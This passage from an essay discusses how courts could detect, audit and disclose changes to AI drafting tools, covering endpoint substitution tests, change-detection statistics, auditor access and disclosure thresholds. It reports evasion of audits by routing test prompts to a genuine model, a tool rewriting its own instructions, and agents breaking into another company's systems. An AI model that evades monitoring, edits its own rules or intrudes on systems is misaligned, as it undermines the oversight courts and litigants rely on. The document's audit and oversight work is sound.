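Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered, for instance by quantising them or adding a hidden watermark to their text. With 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, it detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5%. It also detected a model trained further on computer code, even though the prompts were fragments of Wikipedia articles. A court might therefore detect a change that mainly affected employment cases even if none of its prompts were about employment.

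In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where customers can reach a particular model) at nine companies. Each endpoint offered one of four Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes, so the researchers could compare it with the original. Eleven endpoints, or 35%, gave measurably different answers. Some differed from the original as much as a different model would. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The researchers disclosed that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and they did not share the results with any of the companies before publication.

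The finding is two years old and does not show that anyone cheated, since a software error can have the same effect as deliberate quantisation. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes replacing one model with another from drift at an endpoint that the provider regards as unchanged. A vendor could therefore truthfully tell a court that it had not replaced the model, even though the drafts had changed.

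When a model's weights are secret, a court can only check whether the model has changed by comparing its current answers with those the same endpoint gave earlier. Someone has to save those earlier answers before there is a dispute, because a party who loses in December cannot go back and collect answers from June.

A company could avoid detection by sending only some requests to a substitute model. Cai and colleagues found that when only 20% of requests went to a quantised model, Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses this problem by estimating, in tests with 16 models, what share of requests goes to a substitute. A company could also recognise the audit prompts and send those to the genuine model. A court could make this harder by using old motions with the names changed, which would look like ordinary work.

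### Watching for changes every hour

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test cheap enough to run every hour. Before a model writes a word, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and some services report the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The researchers sent the letter "x", asked for one token back and recorded these numbers. The numbers vary slightly between requests, but their averages shift when the model changes, and the method could detect as little as one step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

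Researchers monitored 189 endpoints at 10 companies for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints appeared to change. When the researchers asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, so nobody outside those companies can be sure what happened. At least one change was probably trivial, because the model's probabilities stayed the same and only the way the service converted them into text seemed to differ.

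Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach reported these probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, they therefore developed a method that needs only the words a model returns. It searches for "border inputs", prompts for which two possible first words of the response are almost exactly tied for most likely. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so a model that used to alternate between the two words starts giving the same one every time.

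The researchers used five such prompts and asked each three times per check. If an unchanged model picks between two words at random, it gives the same word three times in a row a quarter of the time. It would do so on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks:

(1/4)⁵ = 1/1,024

The researchers searched 131 endpoints and found border inputs on up to 78% of them. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. Hourly checks would have cost about $0.52 per endpoint a year. The method failed on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the researchers could not see the first word the model produced.

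After a system changes, the old border inputs may no longer work, and the court would have to find new ones. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses one fixed set of prompts for every model, which makes it easier to compare results from one year to the next.

The changes a court can detect depend on where it runs these tests. Testing a rented model directly through the model company's API would miss an edit to Learned Hand's instructions. Testing through Learned Hand itself could catch the edit, but it might also raise an alarm whenever the publisher added new appellate decisions, unless the vendor provided a test copy with a frozen document collection. A daily test with a 1% false alarm rate would also produce three or four false alarms a year.

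An alarm shows only that something changed. To find out whether the change affects litigants, the court would have to run its test motions through the system and measure how often the outcomes differ from before.

### Whether anyone can connect an answer to an assessment

In criminal cases, a chain of custody records who has held a piece of evidence, so that a court knows the blood sample in the laboratory is the one from the scene. For an AI system, a chain of custody is a checkable link between the version someone evaluated and the version now in use. In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published a scorecard on how much of that link outsiders can check. They used public documents and ordinary customer access to assess nine companies that offer their own models and seven that host models.

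Seven of the nine model companies published numerical safety results, but none of the nine gave outsiders a way to match an answer from its API to the evaluation of the version that produced it. For example, the GPT-5 report gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while OpenAI's customers can request a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07. A court whose tool used that snapshot could not tell from the report which results applied.

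Anthropic came closest, because it named a fixed version that customers could request and stated that it had evaluated the final release. But some of the scores it reported were the highest from several internal versions, and customers could not check that the API was serving the named version.

One person scored all the companies. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently, so there is no measure of how often two raters would agree. The finding that no company provided the full link is probably more reliable than the rankings, because the researchers searched for counterexamples. The scorecard measures what companies disclose publicly, and a company may keep better records internally.

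Replicate, one of the seven hosts, provides a stronger link by identifying each version by a hash of its contents and letting customers request older versions by that hash. If an assessor noted the hash in June, a party could request the same version in December and run the disputed motion again. Without attestation, the party would still have to trust Replicate to run the requested version. But the disputed draft would at least be linked to a permanent identifier, which a name like deepseek-chat does not provide.

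### Contracts that restrict testing

The terms of service may forbid testing even where it is technically easy. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine model companies restrict benchmarking. Cohere prohibits it explicitly. Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI more broadly prohibit using their services to compete with them, and could try to apply that prohibition to benchmarking. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models under such a clause, and press reports at the time mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

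The broader clauses should not normally apply to a court that checks its own drafting tool, because the court is not building a rival product. They could still discourage an expert witness who also advises AI companies, or a university that develops its own models. Abraham and Bucknall suggest when companies should disclose changes, and propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing done for research, auditing or governance.

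Until there is one, a court buying a tool can ask for permission to test it. Permission from Learned Hand alone might not be enough, because all three companies that supply its models have clauses of the broader kind. The contract would need to require the vendor to get those companies' written consent, and would need to let the court share the results with the parties.

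## Measuring a gain in capability from outside

An alarm from one of these checks does not show whether the drafting tool can now do more. A capability gain is harder to establish than a change because the court has to know what each version can do at its best, which no test measures directly.

In the age discrimination case, a tool that finds the manager's remark deep in the 900-page deposition can process a transcript that long. A tool that misses it may lack that ability, or its instructions may have asked for a one-page summary, or the vendor may have limited its computing time. A test score is therefore a lower bound on capability, because the tool might do better under other conditions.

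A measured gain is the difference between two lower bounds on capability, so it can be too high or too low. Suppose the court tests both versions with its usual instructions, and an expert then spends a week looking for better instructions.

| | Court's usual instructions | Best instructions found |
|---|---|---|
| June version | 80% correct | 86% correct |
| December version | 86% correct | 87% correct |

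In everyday use the tool has improved by six percentage points. But the June version could already reach 86%, and the best scores found for the two versions differ by only one point, so most of the improvement is in how the tool usually performs. The six-point improvement affects the parties either way. The best scores matter more to someone who wants to know whether the vendor has supplied a more capable system than the one the court assessed.

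### A test that a court could run

The court would start with a set of motions that the vendor has never seen. Several experienced judges would decide each one independently, without seeing any AI draft, and the decisions on which they agreed would form the answer key. The motions on which they disagreed are probably the hardest, so the court should keep them as a second set. The court can still use these to check whether the new version leans towards one side more than the old one did.

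Published rulings make poor test cases because they may be in a model's training data, and the model may then recall the result instead of working it out. The court could use unpublished motions or pay lawyers to write new ones. It would need new motions for each round of testing, since running a motion through the tool usually reveals it to the vendor and the model company.

If the December test uses new motions, the June version has to answer them too, so someone must still be able to run it in December. If the vendor has kept it, both versions can answer the same motions on the same day, using the same document collection. Otherwise the court can only compare the December version's score on new motions with the June version's score on old ones, and one set may be easier.

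Each version of the system should answer every motion several times so that the court can compare the versions' usual answers. Anyone who grades the written reasons should not know which version wrote them.

The court should also break down the scores by type of case and by party. In the earlier example of 1,000 motions, overall accuracy would rise even if 36 of the 40 new errors hurt employees. The court could make the same comparison for people without lawyers, whose papers may be harder for the tool to interpret.

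### How many cases the test needs

When two versions answer the same motions, the motions that both get right or both get wrong do not help to show which version is more accurate. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a paper on the size of language-technology experiments, describes McNemar's test as the standard method for such paired results. It uses only the number of motions gained, *b*, and the number lost, *c*:

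χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

A change in accuracy can be tested by counting the motions the system gained (wrong before the change, right after it) and those it lost (right before, wrong after). The test statistic is the square of the difference between these counts, divided by their sum. If accuracy has not changed, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. With 100 motions gained and 40 lost, it is 60² / 140, or about 25.7, so the improvement is almost certainly real.

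A court would want a smaller test than 1,000 motions. Stata's *power pairedproportions*, a manual page for a statistics program, gives a formula for the number needed. With *g* as the share of motions gained and *l* as the share lost:

*n* = ((1.96√(*g* + *l*) + 0.84√(*g* + *l* − (*g* − *l*)²)) / (*g* − *l*))²

The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of finding a difference when there is none. The value 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. If the new version gains 10% of motions and loses 4%, the formula gives a sample size of about 303 motions. In a typical test of that size, the new version would gain about 30 and lose about 12.

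If each version answered a separate set, the court would need about 615 motions per version, or 1,230 in all. Pairing reduces the number because a motion that is difficult for one version is usually difficult for the other. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found a similar saving in 40 comparisons from a public ranking of models, where the formula for separate sets typically required 2.15 times as many questions. Keeping the June version available could therefore spare judges from deciding more than 900 extra test motions.

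With a test of only 50 motions, the court would detect this six-point gain about one time in five. Detecting a smaller gain requires a much larger test. If the new version gained 8% and lost 6%, for a net gain of two points, the court would need about 2,745 motions.

These figures refer to each version's usual answers. Suppose each version gives its less usual answer 5% of the time on every motion. A single run of each would then show about 13.1% gained and 7.7% lost, and the court would need about 559 motions instead of 303. Running each version five times and taking the majority answer reduces the 5% to about 0.1%, so 303 motions would again be roughly enough. This requires 3,030 drafts, but computing time costs far less than judges' time. Repetition doesn't settle motions on which the tool gives each answer equally often, so the court should report those separately.

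Related motions also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Kotawala first found that four of nine comparisons between neighbouring models on the MMLU-Pro benchmark had too few questions to meet the usual 5% and 80% standards. When Kotawala allowed for similarities between questions on the same subject, the number rose to six. Ten motions from the same lawsuit are related in much the same way, so a court should draw its test motions from many lawsuits.

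A court's expert could also miscalculate the number of questions needed. In Kotawala's worked example, the correct number is 1,028, but a tempting shortcut with three common formulas or calculators gives 515. The choice of test matters less. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the standard version and the mid-p version need almost the same number of cases, while the "exact conditional" version needs more.

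The court would need about 303 employment cases to detect the same change in that group alone. Testing many groups separately also raises the risk of a false alarm. With six independent groups and a 5% risk in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26%, so the court should set a stricter threshold for each group.

McNemar's test detects only a net change in accuracy, so the court should report outcome churn as well.

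### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose the court runs 300 motions and both versions usually give the same answer to every one. The update could still change some outcomes, because the test might have missed the affected motions by chance. If the update changes a share *p* of all motions, the probability of finding none in 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%:

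(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The court can therefore be 95% confident that the update changes no more than about 1% of outcomes. In a court that decides 10,000 similar motions a year, that could still mean about 100 changed outcomes a year. To lower the limit to 10 a year, the court would need to test about 3,000 motions and find no changed outcomes.

The limit is looser for smaller groups. If only 60 of the 300 motions came from employment cases and none of their outcomes changed, the update could still change nearly 5% of employment outcomes. The test also provides little evidence about motions unlike those it included, such as one with 50,000 pages of exhibits.

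### Getting the best out of a system

Elicitation means trying to bring out a system's best performance, for example with better prompts, extra tools or more computing time. A score from a test that allowed none of these may be far below what the system can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a review of academic AI research, argues that a capability claim made without describing the test conditions is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

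In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of extra computing time. The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far more tokens than usual. When a model's working text grew too long, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary so that the model could continue.

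| Benchmark | Usual token limit | New limit | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

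The mathematics result is uncertain because the test had only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. The gains on the two computing benchmarks were small partly because the usual limits were already high. The HealthBench result is more surprising, because models hardly improved despite receiving more than 600 times as many tokens. Drafting a ruling may resemble HealthBench more than mathematics, because it also requires a written answer that covers a list of expected points, but the study included no legal tasks.

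Letting a model submit several answers raised scores by 6 to 17 points. This probably overstates what a court would gain, because the researchers counted the best answer, while a judge normally receives one draft. On HealthBench, models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On Humanity's Last Exam, further attempts added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when it was not told, as would be the case halfway through drafting a real motion.

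Newer models generally scored higher when they had more tokens. A court that tested both versions with a tight token limit could therefore miss much of the gain. McFadyen and colleagues recommend giving each generation of models the same budget and reporting scores across a range of budgets. The court could test both versions at the vendor's usual limit, then at ten times that.

The software around a model can make a large difference to its performance, as it did with the Darwin Gödel Machine. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a stronger AI model built that software for a weaker one. Across 72 runs, the weaker model's scores rose substantially on tasks about what people believe and intend. The gains were largest where the weaker model had been making errors that better software could correct. A vendor might similarly improve its tool's handling of discrimination cases by giving it a procedure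 for tracking which manager knew what.

Ringe (2026), in *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level*, asked four models to identify the methods of interpretation used in sentences from decisions of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. Automatically optimized prompts did not consistently outperform prompts written by an expert. A court could therefore start with instructions from an experienced research attorney and give the attorney the same time to improve them for each version of the AI system.

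### What legal benchmarks measure

Ready-made benchmarks would save a court much of this work, but few resemble a judge's job. The survey *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026) divides benchmark tasks into making decisions and generating text, such as a summary of an opinion. A drafting tool has to do both, and good reasons are little use if they support the wrong order.

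*Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) came closer to judicial work by using 74 questions from Brazil's examinations for new judges, 16 of which required a complete judgment. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest of the 23 models tested, with 6.97 out of 10, though newer models have since appeared. Average scores across all models were lowest for civil judgments (3.89), followed by criminal judgments (4.39) and questions of legal analysis (4.68).

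Four AI models graded the answers against the official marking guides. They ranked the tested models almost identically, but they could share biases, such as a preference for long, formal answers. Pires and colleagues recommend checking a sample with human graders. They also could not rule out that the questions had been in some models' training data.

*Magis-Bench* also shows how hard it is to compare successive versions of a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 6.18, almost 0.8 points below its successor, but the margins of error for the top five models overlapped. Comparing the two models' scores question by question might settle whether the newer one was really better.

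An average score is also weak evidence of the quality of a particular argument. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on European Court of Human Rights cases, law students and AI models graded the reasoning instead of the predicted outcome. A court could use the same approach to check whether an update had changed the reasons in its drafts but not the results.

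Discretion is harder to test with a single answer key because two careful judges may reasonably disagree, for example about whether to let a party submit evidence late. The *JusticeAxis* benchmark partly addresses this problem by separating rigid rule-following from ungrounded discretion, but it still compares each judgment with a preferred answer. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks largely ignore how a judge's legal philosophy shapes decisions. In its tests, leading models identified the philosophy expressed in judicial opinions about as consistently as people with legal training did. However, recognising a judge's approach is easier to score than deciding when fairness should override a strict deadline.

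*Magis-Bench* also largely leaves out credibility. In one sample question, the facts are given and candidates may not add any, so they don't have to decide which witness to believe. This matters less for summary judgment, where American judges generally may not weigh the credibility of witnesses. But if a vendor extended its tool to findings of fact after a trial, a high benchmark score would be weak evidence that the tool was ready.

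### Whether sending questions is enough

All these tests need only black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that such access is too limited. A system can receive far more inputs than anyone could test, so an auditor who finds no failure cannot conclude that none exists. Auditors also cannot examine parts such as filters separately, and a company that knows the test can correct the tested answers without fixing the underlying fault.

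An auditor with access to a model's weights and internal calculations can use other methods. The auditor can train the model a little further to look for abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out. Casper and colleagues also give the example of a model that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. Questions alone can reveal instances of this, but finding no trace of the user's politics in the model's internal calculations would be stronger evidence that the model could not adapt to them. These methods were still developing when the paper appeared.

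| Access | What the auditor can use | What it could show about a court tool |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Which test motions come out differently |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | How close the tool came to the opposite answer |
| White-box | Weights, all internal calculations and further training | Abilities that the court's prompts do not bring out |
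| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, data and the company's own tests | What the vendor changed and what it already knew about the effects |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor needs and emphasises its advantages. An auditor can use the same method on any model and repeat the questions cheaply. The paper describes the results as faithful to how the system behaves in practice, but a system may perform differently when tested than in use.

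*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, November 2026) suggests that the access an auditor needs depends on the question. The researchers trained small programs to act as auditors and varied the programs' size, their access to the audited model and the number of queries they could make. When the programs estimated the gap between the model's average predictions for two groups, extra queries generally helped more than access to the model's internals. A court that wants to compare the tool's results for employers and employees should therefore spend money on more test cases first.

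When a developer instead answered a question with the model's response to some other input, an auditor who saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing, no matter how many queries they made. Internal information helped most. Both experiments used small models with five inputs, so they are only a rough guide to a drafting tool.

A third experiment, on detecting lies, used four large language models. With 3,000 transcripts but no internal information, the auditing programs scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only 100 transcripts and one internal layer of the model, they scored 0.92. But programs with full access and the most data scored 0.99 on the kinds of lies they had trained on and only 0.67 on other kinds. White-box access can also give a court false confidence if its auditor has prepared for a different problem from the one it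 faces.

### Access under confidentiality

A vendor can let someone examine its software without publishing it. Casper and colleagues describe how an auditor could send an analysis to the company's servers and receive the results without being able to copy the model's weights. The auditor could first develop the analysis on a mock version of the model. For more sensitive work, the auditor could visit a secure room at the company, much as nuclear inspectors visit sites. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, which financial auditors already follow, would limit what the auditor could take away.

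The vendor of a tool like Learned Hand could supply the most useful information itself: the old and new instructions, the filter settings, the routing rules and the results of its own tests. It probably could not supply the weights of models it rents. A court-appointed expert could examine the vendor's material and give the parties a report that left out trade secrets. The expert would need white-box access from a model company only if that material and the test motions did not explain the change.

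*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) similarly suggests matching access to the size of an update. Black-box access and minimal information might be enough for a minor update, while a significant jump in capability might call for grey-box access and substantial information. But someone has to know how large the jump is before choosing the level of access. A court could begin with the black-box test and require more access if accuracy or outcome churn passed a preset limit.

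Companies still largely decide how much outsiders see, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers later investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues write that the investigation covered seven questions agreed in advance, that the researchers could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. A court can negotiate better terms before it buys a tool, including the right for its expert to query both the old and new versions and for a judge to review anything the vendor wants to remove from the expert's report.

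## Whether there should be a duty, and which changes it should cover

A court that negotiates good access to its vendor's records can find out what an update did and still tell nobody. The case for making it tell the parties has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A party must have a fair chance to answer whatever may decide the case.
2. A change to an adjudicative AI system can alter which arguments succeed.
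3. The parties cannot discover the change themselves.
4. Whoever knows about the change should therefore tell them while they can still respond.

Few judges would dispute the parties' right to answer, but it is less clear whether that right extends to an AI draft. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that a judge should tell the parties if an AI draft or recommendation influenced the judgment, and should possibly give them the AI's report. It also recommends keeping the prompt and the retrieved documents in a record that the parties can obtain.

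The treatment of law clerks complicates the case for a disclosure duty. A clerk's memo may influence a judge as much as an AI draft does, yet the parties never see it, and nobody notifies them when a new clerk starts work. But a new clerk affects one judge's cases, while an update to an AI tool can shift the drafts of every judge who uses it in the same direction within a day. Because parties don't see clerks' memos either, it is still easier to justify a right to know that the system has changed than a right to respond to every summary it writes.

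*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) gives an example from disability benefits of how retraining a model could change which arguments succeed. A model that relied mainly on work history might rely on medical evidence after retraining. Even if it approved the same share of claims, claimants would need to present their cases differently.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had AI models score research proposals, then replaced each model with a newer one from the same family. Across three replacements, between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top-scoring 30% changed. In the worst case, the new model gave 93% of proposals the same score but still wrote a specific justification for each. The models were fairly small and no court was involved, but a judge reading such justifications would have no sign that the tool had stopped telling strong cases from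 weak ones.

Some parties are more likely than others to discover a change. A law firm that defends 300 employment cases a year may notice a new pattern in tentative rulings, but an employee who sues once will not. Not disclosing changes therefore favours frequent litigants, which strengthens the case for a duty to disclose.

The argument supports disclosing changes that could affect a party's case, whoever or whatever made them. A harmful instruction does an employee the same harm whether a vendor or the tool wrote it. Self-modification makes the duty harder to carry out, because the people who owe it may not know that anything has changed.

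### Whether consent survives a later change

Sir Geoffrey Vos, the senior civil judge in England and Wales, wants more than notice when a machine makes the decision. In *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (2026), an August lecture in Sydney, he argues that courts should not impose machine-made decisions without the parties' fully informed consent. He sees no objection in principle to commercial parties choosing an AI arbitrator. But the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees an "independent and impartial tribunal", and he thinks an AI can probably never be one, though he acknowledges others disagree.

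Vos does not discuss what happens if the system changes after the parties consent. Suppose a builder agrees in March to use the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, and the association replaces the underlying model in May. If he consented to whatever software the association chose to run, his consent still applies, but it was hardly fully informed. Even a minor repair would end his consent if it covered only the exact version running in March.

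It is more workable to read the claimant's consent as covering a system only within stated limits. When he files, the arbitration association would tell him what the system does, how well it performs and which changes may occur before the award. If a change fell outside that description, the association would have to get fresh consent or use the old version. It should ask both sides before anyone knows how the new version would decide, because otherwise the side that expects to lose will refuse.

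On this view, judges who only take assistance from AI do not need the parties' consent. But Vos considers the line between machine-assisted and machine-made decisions the hardest problem in the area. He predicts that a judge faced with 1,000 machine recommendations will approve them under pressure of time and cost. Some litigants might then get a machine-made decision without being asked for their consent. Notice of changes protects litigants less than consent would, but it applies to both kinds of decision.

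### Objections to a duty

Human judges also change their minds without anyone notifying the parties. A judge may return from a conference with a new view of expert evidence, for example. Vos warns against "illogically holding AI to a different standard". *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) points out that identical cases can come out differently before different judges, or even the same judge, and that judges' reasoning is itself hidden. In the tests reported by *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), people disagreed with one another much more than AI models did.

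The same disclosure standard can arguably apply to human judges and AI systems. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) argues that an opaque decision procedure can threaten the autonomy of the people it affects, whether a human or an AI system carries it out. The standard may still require more of software, because software can be tested in ways that a judge cannot. *Generative Gap Filling* notes that a model's uncertainty can be measured. A court can also run the June and December versions of a tool on the same 300 motions, but it cannot test how a judge would have ruled on them a year ago.

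The comparison with a judge who learns fits some changes better than others. Adding new appellate decisions to a tool's document collection is like a judge keeping up with the law. Replacing the model is more like reassigning the case to another judge, which the parties find out about because the new judge's name appears on the file. The objection therefore supports exempting routine additions from the duty, but only weakly supports exempting a new model.

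Another worry is that people will stop reading the notices. If a vendor adds decisions every night, retrains the tool every quarter and replaces the model twice a year, a duty to announce every change would produce 371 notices a year. Ferrario and Hatherley treat such overload as a failure of transparency. They propose a threshold for disclosure and different amounts of detail for different readers. In their example of a hospital tool for stroke patients, doctors would see a short banner with the update's date and the patients it may affect. They could tap once to open a summary, and auditors would have a full record.

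Vendors may object that disclosure would expose trade secrets or help people game the system. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) argues that error rates and the distribution of outcomes across groups can be disclosed without either risk. If those figures look wrong, the decision-maker would have to explain them, and further disclosure could follow in stages or go only to certain audiences. The paper also warns that companies and public bodies can use secrecy claims to hide bias or poor work. For material that really is secret, Caputo suggests disclosure under a protective order, which would let the court and a challenger's experts see the material while keeping it from the public.

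Cofone and Strandburg limit gaming to socially undesirable behaviour that wins someone an unwarranted result, which rightly excludes some uses of knowledge about a tool. Suppose a new version of a tool often misses evidence after page 500 of a transcript. An employee's lawyer who responds by quoting the key remark in her brief is helping the court, but an employer's lawyer who pads the transcript to push the remark past page 500 is gaming the tool. A public notice could therefore say that the tool has become less reliable on long records, with the exact page disclosed only to the court and its expert.

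A duty could also lead to more appeals. Some losing parties would cite an update notice, especially in the first few years. But a party who receives the notice before the ruling can object then, and an appellate court can ask why she did not. If the notice names the type of case affected, parties in other types of case also have weaker grounds for appeal. Caputo similarly expects clearer explanations of benefits decisions to focus appeals on what is in dispute, but he gives no figures. A court rule could state that an update is not by itself a ground for appeal.

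Judges are likely to object most strongly that disclosure intrudes on their deliberations. *AI's impact in California courts* (Adams, 2026) reports that judges and legislators in the state already disagree about how to balance judicial independence against transparency. Before it adopted guidelines, the Supreme Court of Victoria told the Victorian Law Reform Commission that it expected to handle many AI issues case by case, using procedural fairness and other common law principles. That approach works poorly for undisclosed updates, because no party can ask for a ruling on an update it doesn't know about.

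A notice can state which version of the AI system processed the papers and how it differs from the last one, without revealing whether the judge read the draft, agreed with it or threw it away. It would still reveal that the court used AI on the case, which judges in England and Wales do not generally have to disclose. A court that wanted to keep that private could instead publish the notice on its website for everyone, though fewer of the affected parties would probably see it.

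### From government agencies to courts

Caputo proposes a fuller scheme than most, but for US government agencies. A "Model and System Dossier" would record what an AI system is for, how it performs for different groups, how the agency monitors it, who is responsible for it and what has changed. A "material-model-change trigger" would determine when an update requires more than a change-log entry. Under "deference to audit", a court would presume that the technical side of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency had followed a defined audit regime, including independent verification. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw.

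The dossier is the easiest to adapt for courts. An agency would add it to the administrative record, the file courts use to review the agency's decisions. Courts have no such file for their own tools, so a clerk or a body such as California's Judicial Council would have to keep the dossier and let the parties see the relevant parts.

A disclosure duty triggered by material changes could apply in courts, but it needs a different justification from the one Caputo gives for agencies. He reasons that an update which materially changes how an agency applies a rule in effect amends the rule, so the agency should follow the amendment procedure. He also describes requirements lighter than a full public consultation, though it is not entirely clear when these would be enough. His reasoning does not fit a court's drafting tool, because the tool does not apply the court's own regulations and the judge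 remains responsible for the law. The better justification in court is the parties' right to respond.

Deference to audits is the hardest part to apply to courts. It assumes that one institution uses the tool and another reviews the result. An appellate court normally decides questions of law for itself, and a well-audited tool can still draft a ruling that is wrong in law. An audit could reasonably support a narrower presumption that a particular update did not change the outcome in a particular kind of case, and a party could rebut that presumption with contrary test results.

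Independence also affects who should do the auditing. Caputo would combine internal units with outside government auditors and central review of high-impact systems. For courts, a judicial council could commission the audit so that the executive doesn't control it. One audit could serve every court that uses the same version, which would reduce the cost. Caputo accepts that his proposal fails if the cost of auditing grows as fast as the complexity of the systems.

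### Three thresholds for disclosure

Caputo considers a change material if it significantly affects outcomes, reasoning or particular populations, and says a new model architecture also deserves closer scrutiny. The agency would set numerical limits for shifts in outcomes in advance. After a material change, it would update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected impact.

Abraham and Bucknall propose three separate triggers, each with its own consequence:

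- A capability trigger applies if a system's benchmark results shift beyond a set amount, its refusals change significantly or it acquires a dangerous capability. The provider must then evaluate the system again.
- A drift trigger applies if the system's answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a calibrated limit. The provider must then update its documentation.
- A component trigger applies whenever someone or something modifies a part such as the instructions, retrieval, routing or tools. The provider must then log and disclose the change within a fixed period.

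They describe their numerical thresholds as illustrative. They warn that a provider could tune a system to the reference tests while its behaviour changed in ways the tests don't cover, and suggest changing the tests regularly or keeping some private.

Ferrario and Hatherley start from a profile of measurements, such as accuracy, robustness and the effectiveness of human oversight. Ranges of these measurements form levels. If an update moves the system to a different level, the response might be to withdraw the update or reassess the system. If the system stays on the same level, users still need to know when it has moved far enough to upset their expectations. With *m*(0) as the measurements at installation and *m*(*t*) as those after an update, the rule is:

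disclose if distance between *m*(0) and *m*(*t*) > ε

The threshold ε depends on the setting. One simple measure of distance is the sum of the absolute changes in all the measurements. Because each version is compared with the installed version, a series of small updates will eventually exceed the threshold. But after that, every later update also triggers disclosure, however small, unless the system moves back within the threshold. A court could avoid this by measuring from the last version it disclosed to the parties, while keeping the installed version as the baseline for full reassessment.

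### Applying the thresholds to one tool

Suppose a court's attorneys keep shortening the passages where its AI drafting tool discusses managers' remarks. The tool then adds to its own standing instructions that it should give little weight to a remark unless the speaker decided to fire the employee. No person chose this instruction, and the model's weights have not changed.

The court compares the old and new versions on 1,000 test motions, 100 of which are employers' requests for summary judgment in employment cases. It runs each motion several times on each version and takes the most common answer. The old version grants 50 of the 100 employment motions, and the new one grants the same 50 and 12 more. According to the answer key, 3 of those 12 changes correct an error and 9 introduce one. The results for the other 900 motions stay the same.

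| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all motions | 80.0% | 79.4% |
| Accuracy, employment motions | 80% | 74% |
| Employment motions granted | 50% | 62% |

The fall in accuracy is too small to be conclusive. With 3 gains and 9 losses, McNemar's statistic is 6² / 12 = 3, below the usual cut-off of 3.84. The shift towards employers is much clearer. If each of the 12 changes had been equally likely to favour either side, all 12 would favour the same side only about once in 2,000 tests:

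2 × (1/2)¹² = 1/2,048

The change is material under Caputo's test because the tool now reasons differently about remarks and the effect falls on one group, employees. A limit on changes in outcomes might not catch it, since the overall rate of granted motions moves by only 1.2 percentage points. Caputo's examples of affected groups are demographic, so treating employees as a group extends the test slightly. The test depends on a change's effects, so it does not matter that the tool made the change itself.

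Abraham and Bucknall's component trigger applies immediately because the instructions changed. It requires no testing, which is a great advantage when a tool modifies itself. However, it would also apply if the tool had only corrected a comma, and the required log entry might not reach the employee before the ruling. The capability trigger probably would not apply, because the tool's overall test performance has not noticeably changed. The drift trigger might not apply either, because only 1.2% of all results changed.

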